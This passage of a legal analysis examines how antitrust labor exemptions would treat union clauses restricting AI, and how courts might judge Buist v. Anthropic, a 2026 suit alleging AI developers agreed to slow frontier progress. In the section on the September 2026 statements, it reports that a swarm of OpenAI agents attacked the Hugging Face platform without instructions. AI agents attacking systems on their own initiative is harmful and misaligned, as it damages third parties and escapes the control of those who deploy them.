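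The exemption can protect conduct that does great damage to a business. In *Hunt v. Crumboch* (1945), the U.S. Supreme Court found no antitrust violation by a union whose actions had put a trucking firm out of business. The second condition, that the union not combine with a non-labor group, is stricter. In *H.A. Artists v. Actors' Equity* (1981), the Court described a non-labor group as people who are not parties to a labor dispute under the Norris-LaGuardia Act. It found that the actors' union, which had licensed theatrical agents, had not combined with any such group.

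### The musicians' ban on recording

The American Federation of Musicians soon tested the exemption with a ban on recording, a technology that was replacing its members. In June 1942 its president, James Petrillo, told Decca, Columbia and RCA that union musicians would stop recording on August 1. The union had about 140,000 members, nearly everyone in the country who played music for a living. The government sued to stop the ban, alleging that the union wanted to destroy the trade in records, keep recorded music off the radio and make stations hire "stand-by" musicians they did not need.

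In *United States v. American Federation of Musicians* (1942), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois treated the conflict over the union's ban as a labor dispute. The government had argued that the Supreme Court had never decided whether a union could use organized pressure to destroy a business for adopting labor-saving devices, and that such a campaign had nothing to do with terms of employment. The judge disagreed. Congress had already described the closed shop, a workplace that hires only union members, as a condition of employment, and he thought the musicians wanted an unusual closed shop that "excludes not only non-union workers but also machines." He therefore had no power under the Norris-LaGuardia Act to stop the ban, and section 20 of the Clayton Act made it lawful.

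In *U.S. v. American Federation of Musicians* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal in a single line. It cited only the Norris-LaGuardia Act and two earlier cases about injunctions, so the affirmance alone only weakly supports the trial judge's broader ruling that the ban broke no federal law. But the Court later treated the case as precedent on that point too. In 1945 it listed the case among the decisions that had followed *Hutcheson*, and in 1965 it cited the case again as an example of lawful conduct by a union acting alone.

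A union of voice actors that refused to record material for training AI voices would have much the same defense as the musicians, because its members would be declining work for their own benefit and without help from any business. The musicians' case gives less support to a signed contract with employers, because the record companies had not yet signed one. The district court did reject, with little discussion, the government's claim that the union was forcing employers into a combination, because the union wanted a contract for its members' benefit.

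### When an employer agrees to the union's demand

An employer is a non-labor group, so a union that makes an agreement with one no longer meets the conditions in *Hutcheson*. Neither the Clayton Act nor the Norris-LaGuardia Act expressly deals with such agreements. If the law stopped there, writers could strike for a clause restricting AI, but a studio that accepted the clause might be joining an illegal restraint. Justice Owen Roberts pointed out this anomaly in 1945, in a separate opinion on an electricians' boycott. The nonstatutory exemption largely resolves it, because federal law can hardly require employers to bargain over a subject and then penalize them for agreeing on it.

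The fullest early account of the exemption came in *Meat Cutters v. Jewel Tea* (1965). Seven butchers' unions in Chicago had a contract clause that prohibited the sale of fresh meat before 9 a.m. or after 6 p.m. In 1957 they negotiated with representatives of 9,000 retailers, nearly all of whom accepted the clause. Jewel Tea, a grocery chain, wanted to sell meat on Friday nights. It signed only after the unions authorized a strike, and then it sued. Most of its stores sold prepackaged meat from self-service counters, and Jewel argued that the counters could stay open in the evening without a butcher.

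The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the unions, though no single opinion had a majority. Justice Byron White, writing for three justices, asked whether the limit on store hours was "so intimately related to wages, hours and working conditions" that labor policy protected it. He also required the unions to have obtained the limit through genuine bargaining, pursuing their own policies and not acting on behalf of another business. White compared the effect on customers and competitors with the strength of the workers' interest. A limit on working hours plainly qualified for the exemption, but a limit on store hours qualified only if evening sales would affect the butchers.

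The trial judge had found that they would. Someone had to restock and clean the counters at night, so either butchers would work late or untrained staff would do their jobs. There would be more meat to prepare during the day. The unions' concern was also long-standing. Chicago butchers had worked 81 hours a week before a strike in 1919, and Jewel's meat cutters had voted 759 to 28 against night work.

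White then wrote that the exemption would not have covered the clause if self-service counters could run at night without butchers, without taking over butchers' tasks and without adding much to their daytime workload. In that case, the clause would have done little except protect some stores from competition by others. This reasoning matters more for AI than the result of the case. A union can usually show that a system that writes scripts threatens its members' work, but it would have more trouble showing this for a product that does something its members have never done and never would have done.

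White also doubted that either side could have claimed the exemption if the unions had demanded a schedule of meat prices and Jewel had agreed, even though higher prices might eventually have supported higher wages. By the same reasoning, a studio and a union could probably agree on what the studio must pay when it uses a synthetic performer, but they would risk losing the exemption if they set a minimum ticket price for AI-generated films.

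Justice Arthur Goldberg, also writing for three justices, would have exempted all collective bargaining over mandatory subjects, because he thought Congress had meant to stop judges and juries from deciding which union goals were legitimate. This simpler, broader rule would make the exemption more predictable, but it would also protect some agreements that drive weaker companies out of business. The Court refused to go that far in a companion case about coal mining.

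### The *Mackey* test and *Brown v. Pro Football*

Lower courts needed a more compact test, and many took one from *Mackey v. National Football League*, which the Eighth Circuit decided in 1976. Players had challenged a league rule that required a team to compensate a player's former team when it signed him after his contract had expired. The rule made teams reluctant to hire such players. Under *Mackey*, a restraint is exempt if it meets three requirements:

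1. It primarily affects only the parties to the collective bargaining relationship.
2. It concerns a mandatory subject of bargaining.
3. It results from genuine, arm's-length bargaining.

The football rule met the first two requirements, since it affected only teams and players and held down the players' pay. It failed the third because the teams had imposed it before the union had any real strength, and the court found that the union had received nothing for leaving it in place. A clause in a collective agreement is therefore not exempt just because both sides signed the agreement.

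In *Clarett v. National Football League* (2004), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, declined to use *Mackey* as the test for the exemption. It put more weight on whether antitrust liability would disrupt the bargaining process. A court in New York could therefore analyze a studio contract somewhat differently from a court that uses *Mackey*.

In *Brown v. Pro Football* (1996), the Supreme Court considered whether the exemption protects employers when the union has refused their terms. After their contract with the players' union expired, the football teams proposed paying members of new "developmental squads" a fixed $1,000 a week. The union wanted each player to negotiate his own salary. The talks reached an impasse, and the teams jointly imposed the fixed wage. A group of 235 squad players sued and won more than $30 million in trebled damages, but an appeals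 court reversed the judgment.

The Supreme Court agreed with the appeals court by 8–1. Labor law lets a group of employers carry out their last good-faith offer after an impasse, and employers who bargain as a group can hardly do this without coordinating. If every such step could lead to an antitrust trial, multi-employer bargaining would be hard to conduct. The Court relied on the facts that the teams had acted during and immediately after the negotiations, that their action grew out of lawful bargaining over a mandatory subject, and that it concerned only the parties. It left open the possibility that employers could be liable for joint conduct too far removed from the bargaining process.

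Under *Brown*, the exemption can work against a union that wants to restrict AI. If talks between the WGA and the studios broke down over a mandatory AI term, the studios could probably impose their last offer jointly, including terms that gave them more freedom to use AI. The writers could still strike, but an antitrust suit would be unlikely to help them.

### When a union helps employers close a market

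The Supreme Court set the first major limit on these exemptions in a case about electrical equipment. Local No. 3 of the electrical workers' union wanted more jobs for its members in New York City. It persuaded contractors to buy equipment only from local manufacturers that employed its members, and persuaded those manufacturers to sell in the city only to contractors that also employed its members. Over time these contracts grew into industry-wide arrangements to control prices and boycott anyone who would not join. Wages rose and hours fell, while local manufacturers charged some New York customers far more for identical goods than they charged elsewhere.

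In *Allen Bradley Co. v. Local Union No. 3* (1945), manufacturers from outside New York City sued an electrical workers' union. Writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, Justice Hugo Black accepted that the union had acted to improve its members' pay and conditions. He still concluded that it was not exempt from antitrust law, because it had helped businesses monopolize a market and fix prices, and Congress had never meant to let a union share its exemption with businesses for that purpose.

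The decision left unions a good deal of freedom. Black wrote that the same boycott would have been lawful if the union had acted alone. He also assumed that an employer's promise not to buy the outside equipment, "standing alone," would not have violated the Sherman Act. The arrangement was illegal because the promise was part of a larger program. The Court therefore told the trial judge to limit the injunction to what the union did in combination with businesses.

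Roberts thought this distinction was unworkable. Many of the manufacturers had resisted the union and signed separately under pressure, knowing that others were signing too. On his reading of the majority opinion, a union could lawfully keep outside manufacturers out of New York in the same way by making a separate contract with every employer. His criticism has force because outside manufacturers lose the same sales either way. In later cases, the Court reduced the problem by looking at what a union promises about other companies and whether it has a bargaining relationship with the company that makes the promise.

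### The coal agreement and mechanization

*United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), the companion case to *Jewel Tea*, concerned an alleged bargain over machines. The trustees of the miners' welfare fund had sued Phillips Brothers, a small coal company, for about $55,000 in unpaid royalties, and the company responded with an antitrust claim against the union. The company alleged that the union and the large coal operators had decided in 1950 that the industry produced too much coal, and had agreed to fix this by eliminating small operators.

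Under the alleged deal, the union stopped trying to control miners' working time, accepted the rapid mechanization of the mines and helped pay for it. In return, wages would rise as machines made each miner more productive. The union would also demand the same wages and royalties from small companies, even if they had no machines or could not afford to pay. A jury awarded Phillips $90,000 before trebling.

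The U.S. Supreme Court held that the alleged agreement, if the company could prove it, was not exempt. A union may agree on wages with a group of employers and then seek the same wages from other employers, even if it suspects that some cannot afford them. But it loses its exemption if it promises the first group that it will impose those terms on others. Justice White reasoned that, under labor policy, a union should bargain with each unit according to the circumstances there, and a union that has made such a promise can no longer settle for less when a strike would harm its members too much. He found that this loss of independence also conflicts with antitrust policy, even if nobody intended to destroy a competitor.

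White also cited an NLRB decision that a car dealer could not delay a union contract until five of its competitors had signed similar ones. By the same reasoning, a studio that feared losing business to rivals could refuse an AI restriction because of the cost, but it could not lawfully insist that the union first impose the restriction on those rivals.

A conspiracy under *Pennington* can be hard to prove. White wrote that a uniform wage policy was not enough and that there had to be other evidence, direct or indirect. Three justices who joined his opinion wrote separately that a jury could infer a violation more readily. Unless the defendants rebutted it, they would have treated an industry-wide wage agreement as sufficient evidence if some operators could not pay the wages and the agreement was made to force them out of business.

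The Court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had wrongly instructed the jury about the union's and operators' lobbying. The coal companies lost the retrial and their appeal to the Sixth Circuit, *Lewis v. Pennington* (1968). In a related suit, the trial judge said he would have found an implied agreement under the ordinary civil standard of proof, but he thought the Norris-LaGuardia Act required clearer proof against a union. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that view in *Ramsey v. United Mine Workers* (1971), holding that the Act required clear proof only of the union's responsibility for acts done in its name. Some plaintiffs did better, including the South-East Coal Company, which won a jury verdict against the union and Consolidation Coal, a large operator, in a case that reached the Sixth Circuit in 1970.

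### A union with no members at the company

In *Connell v. Plumbers & Steamfitters* (1975), a plumbers' union, Local 100, pressured Connell, a general contractor whose employees it had never tried to represent. Those employees belonged to other unions, and Local 100 disclaimed any interest in representing them. Connell put its plumbing and mechanical work out to bid and hired both union and nonunion subcontractors. In November 1970 Local 100 demanded that Connell give this work only to firms that had a contract with the union. When Connell refused, the union picketed one of the company's building sites. Connell sued in state court to stop the picketing. After the case moved to federal court, Connell signed the agreement under protest and added a claim under the Sherman Act.

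The U.S. Supreme Court held, 5–4, that the agreement had no nonstatutory exemption. Local 100's goal of organizing subcontractors was legal, but it pursued that goal by closing part of the market to nonunion firms, even if their advantage in bidding came from more efficient methods rather than lower wages. The Court distinguished this restraint from the reduced competition that naturally follows when employers agree on pay and conditions. It also stressed that the agreement was outside any collective bargaining relationship and not limited to a particular building site.

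The union had relied on the exception for construction sites in section 8(e), the ban on hot cargo agreements, and the Court found that the exception did not apply. The Court left whether the agreement violated the Sherman Act for further proceedings. Whenever an exemption fails, the plaintiff still has to prove an unreasonable restraint.

Under *Connell*, a union risks losing the exemption if it tries to restrict AI in companies where it has no members. For example, an actors' union could lose it by picketing an advertising agency until the agency agreed to hire only production companies that had signed the union's AI terms. The agency would not be bargaining over its own employees' work, and the agreement would exclude production companies that had not signed, even if their AI methods were better.

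### A checklist for AI clauses

A union or employer can use these questions to judge whether an AI restriction is likely to be exempt:

1. Did the union act alone? If it used peaceful means such as a strike or a refusal to work, and acted in its own interest, the statutory exemption should apply. If an employer agreed to the restriction, the remaining questions matter.
2. Does the union bargain for employees of each company that made the promise? If not, the agreement resembles the one in *Connell*.
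3. Does the restriction protect pay, hours, working conditions or work that the employees do? *Jewel Tea* and *Mackey* both require a close connection of this kind.
4. Did the union want the restriction for its own members, and did it win the restriction through real bargaining? A clause that employers wrote to protect themselves from competition is much weaker.
5. Did the union promise to impose the restriction on anyone else? *Pennington* removes the exemption if it did.
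6. Is the clause part of a plan among businesses to fix prices or keep competitors out? Under *Allen Bradley*, the union's participation does not protect such a plan.

A court would probably exempt a contract in which several studios promise the WGA that they will not use AI-generated scripts in place of covered writers on their own productions. The WGA bargains for writers at all of these studios, and the clause protects work those writers already do. AI is probably a mandatory subject of bargaining here because the studios would be replacing people rather than leaving a line of business. The clause stops the studios from competing through cheaper scripts, but *Pennington* allows a union and a group of employers to remove competition over labor costs among themselves. An AI company would lose sales, but so did the door manufacturers in the Supreme Court's case on work preservation.

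Evidence about the clause's origin could change that result. If a studio's emails showed that the studios had wanted the ban to stop one another from releasing cheap AI films, and had asked the union to propose it, a plaintiff could argue that the union was acting for the employers. The clause's scope matters too. If it also banned a service that translated old film reviews, a job no covered writer had ever done, it would resemble the hypothetical restriction in *Jewel Tea* that protected no real interest of the workers.

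Now suppose the same studios are worried about a new company that makes animated series almost entirely with AI. They accept the ban only after the WGA promises to demand it from every independent producer, including the new company. These studios would be defending human work against a rival that relied on machines, whereas the large coal operators allegedly used mechanization against small companies that could not afford it. That difference would not help the studios, because the union would still have given up its freedom to decide what to ask of other employers.

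The studios would face a similar problem if they promised the union not to distribute the rival's series. If they had planned this together to keep the rival out of the market, the case would resemble *Allen Bradley*. Even without such a plan, the union could hardly claim that the promise protected its members' jobs if the studios would never have hired writers for those series. The promise might also violate section 8(e).

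The WGA could still, on its own, ask the new company for the terms it had won from the studios. It could hold to that demand even if it expected the company to struggle, as long as it remained free to accept less. Identical demands on every producer would not prove a conspiracy, so the company would need evidence of a promise to the studios, perhaps a side letter or notes from the bargaining sessions.

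## When public statements and parallel slowdowns count as an agreement

The labor exemptions do not protect AI developers that promise one another to slow down, because no union is a party to the agreement. The developers' first defense is usually that they made no agreement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act does not cover independent decisions, even if four developers all delay their models in the same month.

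### How plaintiffs prove an agreement

Direct proof of an agreement might be a signed document or an executive's testimony that rivals exchanged promises. Few conspirators leave such evidence, and the law does not require it. In *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984), the Supreme Court described an agreement as "a conscious commitment to a common scheme." Competitors can make that commitment without a contract and sometimes without speaking to one another.

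The leading example is *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). The manager of a Texas cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as addressees. He wanted them to stop cheaper cinemas from showing their major films for less than 25 cents or in double features. The distributors imposed these terms in several cities. The government had no direct evidence of an agreement among them.

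The Supreme Court nevertheless upheld the finding of a conspiracy. A distributor that imposed the terms alone risked losing business, but all of them could expect higher profits if they acted together, and each knew that the others had received the same proposal. The Court held that it was enough that they took part "knowing that concerted action was contemplated and invited." By this reasoning, a court could treat one developer's public essay as an invitation and its rivals' later conduct as acceptance.

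The main limit on this inference is that companies in a concentrated market naturally react to each other. If one of two gas stations at a crossroads raises its price, the other may follow because it expects both to earn more. In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993), a case about cigarette prices, the Supreme Court called this kind of coordination "not in itself unlawful." Similarly, Google might see that Anthropic had delayed a model and decide it had time for two more months of safety tests. Subscribers would get slower progress, as they would under a pact, but neither company would have promised anything.

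Courts look for "plus factors," facts that make parallel conduct hard to explain without an agreement. Typical examples are conduct that would hurt a company if its rivals did not join in, and private communications just before everyone changed course. The Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal courts in California, applied this approach in *In re Musical Instruments and Equipment Antitrust Litigation* (2015). Guitar makers had adopted similar limits on advertised prices and attended the same trade association meetings. The court upheld the dismissal because each manufacturer had its own motive to satisfy a powerful retailer, and attending meetings did not suggest an illegal agreement.

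How much evidence a plaintiff needs depends on the stage of the lawsuit. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone and internet subscribers alleged that regional phone companies had agreed to stay out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court held that a complaint must contain enough facts to make an agreement plausible, and that parallel conduct alone is not enough. The subscribers had also quoted a phone company's chief executive, who said that competing in a rival's territory might bring in a quick dollar "but that doesn't make it right." The Court found this remark insufficient, partly because he had also given business reasons for staying out.

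A plaintiff who gets past that stage can demand internal documents and question executives under oath. The defendants may then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. Under *Matsushita v. Zenith* (1986), the plaintiff must then present evidence that "tends to exclude the possibility" that the defendants acted independently. The less economic sense the alleged conspiracy makes, the stronger that evidence has to be. In *Matsushita*, American television makers claimed that Japanese rivals had conspired to sell at a loss for two decades, and the Court doubted that they had any reason to do so.

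### The statements of June to September 2026

In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, an arm of Anthropic, published an essay on recursive self-improvement, the prospect of AI systems that design their own successors. In it, Anthropic forecast that it would join a verified pause. Felstead (2026) reports in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that Anthropic thought a credible pause would require several well-funded developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and check that the others had stopped. They would also have to settle what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic warned that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without giving the world the wider deliberation it lacked.

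As Felstead points out, commitments, notices, verification and consequences for defectors would make a pause more effective, but they would also create a legal problem by proving that an agreement existed and what its terms were. The June essay described such an arrangement but did not set one up.

On September 12, Anthropic's Dario Amodei made a more concrete proposal. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without instructions to do so. He proposed three steps:

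1. Each developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this step regardless of what others did.
2. Developers in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress."
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei acknowledged that some forms of the second step would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. He wrote that it would help if the government mediated discussions between developers or at least enabled them. The government would not have to take part, but it would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations," as Huamani reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

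His rivals Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with the proposals that day, according to Huamani's account of the lawsuit. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), an essay critical of Amodei that appeared before the suit, also describes Altman and Musk as responding favorably.

Two days after the essay, Altman welcomed the idea of a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but wrote that "we do not believe we need to wait for an anti-trust exemption" or for legislation "to begin the work of providing this confidence."

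On September 15, OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks to "prioritize safety" (Yildirim 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). Lehane saw no need for an antitrust exemption for this work, the Norwegian outlet Digi.no reported, citing Bloomberg (*OpenAI samarbeider med Anthropic og Google om KI-sikkerhet*). He did not name SpaceXAI as a participant in the reported remarks.

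### The complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic*

On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* in federal court for the Northern District of California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that they live in Florida and California and pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. They want to represent a nationwide class of paying subscribers to these services, and they seek treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

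*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a complaint alleging a horizontal agreement among Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google to slow the improvement of competing products. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' responses as acceptance. They say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public." Their complaint relies on executives' statements and press reports, and cites no internal documents, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings.

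The plaintiffs also argue that the discussion of a waiver shows the companies knew the risk. Amodei asked for government permission, Altman declined to wait for it, and Lehane then confirmed that talks were under way. The plaintiffs say no waiver exists, Congress has passed no exemption, and no agency has ordered a slowdown. They argue that the request shows the companies understood their conduct as coordination, and that the decision to go ahead shows intent.

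The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, according to Stan. They also do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, told reporters that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety. So the two sides may agree on much of the danger but disagree about whether competitors are allowed to respond to it together.

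*The Buist lawsuit credibly argues* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) includes an AI-generated summary that mentions a further allegation that a working group of the companies had operated since July. If the plaintiffs can support this allegation, it would matter more than the essays, because it would mean the competitors were in private contact before the public statements.

### Whether the replies accepted an offer

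Public praise for a proposal is weak evidence of a promise to carry it out. Amodei's second step gave no rate of progress, start date or test that a model would have to pass, so a developer that endorsed "pacing" could have meant slower training, longer safety tests or support for legislation. In *Interstate Circuit*, by contrast, the cinema manager's letter stated an exact price, so each distributor knew what joining the plan meant. Section 1 does not require the precision of a commercial contract, but a court would still have to identify the common scheme the four companies had joined.

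Altman's words are similarly ambiguous. In the quoted sentence, he proposed to start "providing this confidence" but did not expressly promise to slow development. The plaintiffs can answer that he was replying to an essay about slowing down, and that a company planning only ordinary safety research would have had little reason to mention an antitrust exemption. OpenAI could respond that it mentioned the exemption because Amodei had, and that it thought an exemption was unnecessary because the joint work was lawful.

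The request for a waiver can also support either side. It might show that Amodei knew he was proposing something illegal, or that he was holding back until the government allowed it. The plaintiffs' case is also harder because companies may jointly ask the government to change the law. The Supreme Court recognized that protection in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr* (1961) and applied it in *Pennington*, the coal case. But *Pennington* also allows a judge to admit evidence of lobbying if it helps show the purpose of other conduct. The essay's appeal to the government probably cannot be the violation itself, although a jury might hear about it.

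Anthropic's June statement is harder to judge because the company said what it expected to do if its rivals did the same. Executives sometimes say such things when they want competitors to move first. In October 2008, the chief executive of the airline AirTran told investors that the main reason it had no fee for a first checked bag was that Delta, its largest competitor in Atlanta, had none. Delta announced a fee two weeks later, and AirTran followed within days. In *In re Delta/AirTran Baggage Fee Antitrust Litigation*, a federal judge in Georgia let passengers' claims proceed in 2010. After years of evidence-gathering, he ruled for the airlines in 2017, and an appeals court agreed in 2018. Delta had its own reasons for the fee, including its merger with Northwest, which already charged one.

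The baggage case suggests that a conditional statement can help a complaint survive but may not be enough to win. Anthropic's condition was also demanding, because it required rivals to slow down in a way that others could verify. If a rival later slowed down and privately proved it to Anthropic, and Anthropic then slowed down too, the exchange would look much more like an offer that the rival had accepted by performing.

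If nobody accepted Amodei's proposal, section 1 does not apply to it, however anticompetitive it was. The FTC can still challenge a rejected invitation under its own statute, which does not require an agreement. In 2006 it challenged Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, for using an earnings call to tell its only major rival how they could end a price war, and Valassis settled. Subscribers could not bring the same claim because private parties cannot sue under the FTC statute. An essay asking the government to supervise talks about safety also differs considerably from an offer to stop undercutting a rival's prices.

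The confirmed talks probably help the plaintiffs more than any of the public statements. In *Twombly*, the subscribers could not say who had made the alleged agreement or when, whereas Lehane identified three companies and a period of several weeks. But he described the subject only as safety, and developers can discuss how to test a model for dangerous abilities without deciding when to release it. Under the Ninth Circuit's guitar decision, meetings give competitors an opportunity to agree but do not prove that they did. A court that allowed the case to proceed would give the plaintiffs access to agendas, messages and release plans that could show what the companies discussed.

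The claim against SpaceXAI looks weakest. Musk responded favorably to the essay, but the public accounts do not show his company taking part in the talks. The plaintiffs could still rely on *Interstate Circuit*, in which no one proved that the distributors had talked to one another. To do so, they would need evidence that SpaceXAI changed its conduct after the essay, because the distributors in that case had imposed the cinema chain's terms.

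### Whether output fell

An agreement can violate section 1 before it has any effect. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), the Supreme Court explained that a price-fixing conspiracy is illegal even if it fails. Whether that principle covers an AI slowdown depends on which legal test applies. But without direct proof of promises, an actual slowdown is an important part of the evidence for an agreement. Subscribers would also have difficulty claiming damages if no slowdown occurred.

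The plaintiffs argue that a pact to make progress "slower than competition would otherwise produce" harms consumers. By that standard, the companies could release a new model in October and still have slowed down, because competition might have brought it in August. Amodei predicted that "progress will still seem fast" and wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress."

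To measure the difference, experts would need the companies' plans from before the alleged agreement. They could compare planned release dates with actual ones and look for training runs that were canceled or scaled down. They would also have to separate the effects of a pact from those of other causes, such as a chip shortage or a safety problem in one model. The plaintiffs filed suit less than a week after the essay, which left almost no time for such evidence to appear.

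If the companies did slow down, the plaintiffs could use Anthropic's own essays against them. The June essay warned about pausing alone, and the September essay promised that coordinated pacing would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage." The plaintiffs could quote both to argue that no developer would have slowed without assurance from the others. The Supreme Court drew the same inference in *Interstate Circuit*, where the distributors also had little reason to act alone.

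The companies could argue that each had its own reason to be careful after the Hugging Face attack, because another incident could have brought lawsuits or regulation. They could also argue that the alleged conspiracy made little sense for some of its supposed members. Karpf notes that Anthropic was ahead in the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for slower progress. A leader might want to preserve its position, but a company that was behind would be agreeing to stay behind. The plaintiffs could reply that all four companies would save money on training while subscribers kept paying the same fees.

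Later events gave the companies another possible explanation for caution. On September 29, six AI companies joined President Trump in signing an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A company that delayed a model to complete an audit could cite the accord. This defense is limited because the accord is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu 2026) also summarized the accord's message to the industry as to press ahead and police itself, which offers little support for a slowdown.

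Anthropic has since described its measures in terms that fit a defense of independent action. In a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls the company's steps "voluntary and unilateral" and a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable," though he still favors slowing down and wants legislation to set speed limits. He also says that job candidates and customers reward Anthropic for good practices, which competitors then copy. If practices spread this way, that is ordinary competition or lawful imitation. But a court would give the word "unilateral" limited weight, because Amodei wrote it after the lawsuit and it does not show what the companies said to one another in private.

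### Whether subscribers suffered an antitrust injury

Private plaintiffs who prove an illegal agreement must also show antitrust injury, meaning harm of the kind the antitrust laws are meant to prevent. The Supreme Court set out this requirement in *Brunswick v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat* (1977). A bowling company had bought failing bowling centers and kept them open. Competing centers sued for the profits they would have made if the failing ones had closed. They lost because the harm they claimed came from facing more competition.

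The subscribers in *Buist* have a stronger position on this point because they say they will receive worse products now that rivals have stopped competing as hard, which is a familiar type of antitrust harm. They also buy directly from the defendants, so they generally avoid the federal rule that bars indirect purchasers from recovering damages.

The plaintiffs' problem is proving an actual loss. According to Huamani, they argue that the slowdown "would reduce" the value of paid subscriptions, which is a future harm. The Clayton Act allows an injunction against "threatened loss or damage," but it allows treble damages only for someone already injured in their business or property. Early in the case, the claim for an injunction is therefore stronger than the claim for damages.

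Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and a pact delays an improved model by three months. If competition would have made the same subscription worth $5 more in each of those months, the loss is $15 and the trebled award is $45. But the subscriber has to prove that the improved model would have arrived at the old price. The developer might have charged extra for it or offered it only to businesses. The value of an upgrade also varies widely between a programmer who uses the service all day and someone who occasionally asks for recipes, which would make it harder to calculate damages for a whole class.

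### Shared climate commitments in *Texas v. BlackRock*

The closest recent comparison to *Buist* is a case about coal, which also tests whether public commitments to a social goal can show an agreement to reduce output. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard in federal court in East Texas. The three asset managers run funds that hold large stakes in competing coal producers. The states alleged that the managers used those stakes to push the producers to mine less coal, raising energy prices and the producers' profits.

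The states cited two investor groups with shared climate goals, Climate Action 100+ and the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, as evidence of a common plan. They also cited the managers' public statements about coal, meetings with mining companies and shareholder votes. The managers denied that they had agreed to reduce coal output and argued that members of the groups made their own investment decisions.

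On August 1, 2025, Judge Jeremy Kernodle dismissed a few state-law claims and let the rest of the case proceed. He concluded that the alleged commitments, together with the managers' later dealings with the coal companies, made an agreement plausible. At that stage he had to accept the states' factual allegations as true, so he did not find that the managers had conspired or had caused coal production to fall.

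The ruling does not bind a court in California, but it helps the *Buist* plaintiffs because it shows that a court may infer an agreement from public pledges whose stated purpose is to protect people from harm. The judge also kept Vanguard in the case even though it had never joined Climate Action 100+ and had left the other group in 2022. SpaceXAI therefore cannot assume that its absence from the confirmed talks will get it dismissed from the lawsuit.

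The coal states also had much more conduct to cite. They described years of votes and meetings after the managers joined the climate groups, while the AI subscribers sued within days of the alleged acceptance. But the subscribers have an advantage in showing that the defendants could carry out an agreement. AI developers decide for themselves when to train and release their models, so each could do its part without persuading another company to act. The asset managers do not mine coal, so the states had to explain how minority shareholders could control the output of the companies they invested in.

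## Which legal test applies to a pact to limit AI capabilities

If the subscribers in *Buist* proved that the four developers had agreed to hold back their models, a court would have to choose between the per se rule and the rule of reason. Its choice would depend on exactly what the developers had promised, since an agreement on "pacing" could be anything from an exchange of test results to a halt in training. Courts classify a restraint by its likely effect on competition and by whether it supports some productive joint work, so calling the agreement a safety measure would not settle which rule applies.

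### The case for the per se rule

A coordinated pause most resembles an agreement to limit output. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court considered a college sports association's plan that capped the number of televised football games and barred colleges from selling their broadcast rights independently. The Court said that judges ordinarily condemn price fixing and output limits among competitors "because the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high." Felstead sees a considerable risk that a court would treat an agreement to pause the same way, since the developers would be agreeing to curtail research, development and the supply of models.

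The developers could reply that they had not reduced output, because a company that withholds a new model can still sell unlimited access to its current one. But the colleges had kept playing football, and the Court was concerned with the broadcasts viewers had lost. Subscribers could similarly argue that the relevant product is the better model, and that the pact cut its supply to zero.

A pact also needs a way to deal with a developer that refuses to join. If the members punish it together, they may be committing a group boycott, which is a separate violation. Courts once condemned most boycotts under the per se rule, but the Supreme Court limited the rule's use against boycotts in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). In that case, a purchasing cooperative of about 100 office-supply retailers had expelled a member without a hearing. The store could still buy from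 the cooperative's warehouse, but it lost the yearly rebate that members received. The Court held that the per se rule did not apply unless the cooperative had market power or exclusive access to something a store needed to compete.

Under that test, developers could probably expel a company from a group that shares safety research without triggering the per se rule. The rule would be much more likely to apply if they agreed to deny the company computing capacity. Google rents such capacity to other developers, and a company without enough of it cannot train a competitive model.

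### The case for the rule of reason

The Supreme Court has sometimes refused to apply the per se rule to an agreement that literally fits one of the rule's categories. In *Broadcast Music, Inc. v. CBS* (1979), often called *BMI*, thousands of composers had licensed their songs through two organizations, each of which sold broadcasters the right to play its whole catalog for one fee. The composers had therefore agreed on a price. The Court still called for the rule of reason, because immediate access to the whole catalog was a product that no composer could offer alone.

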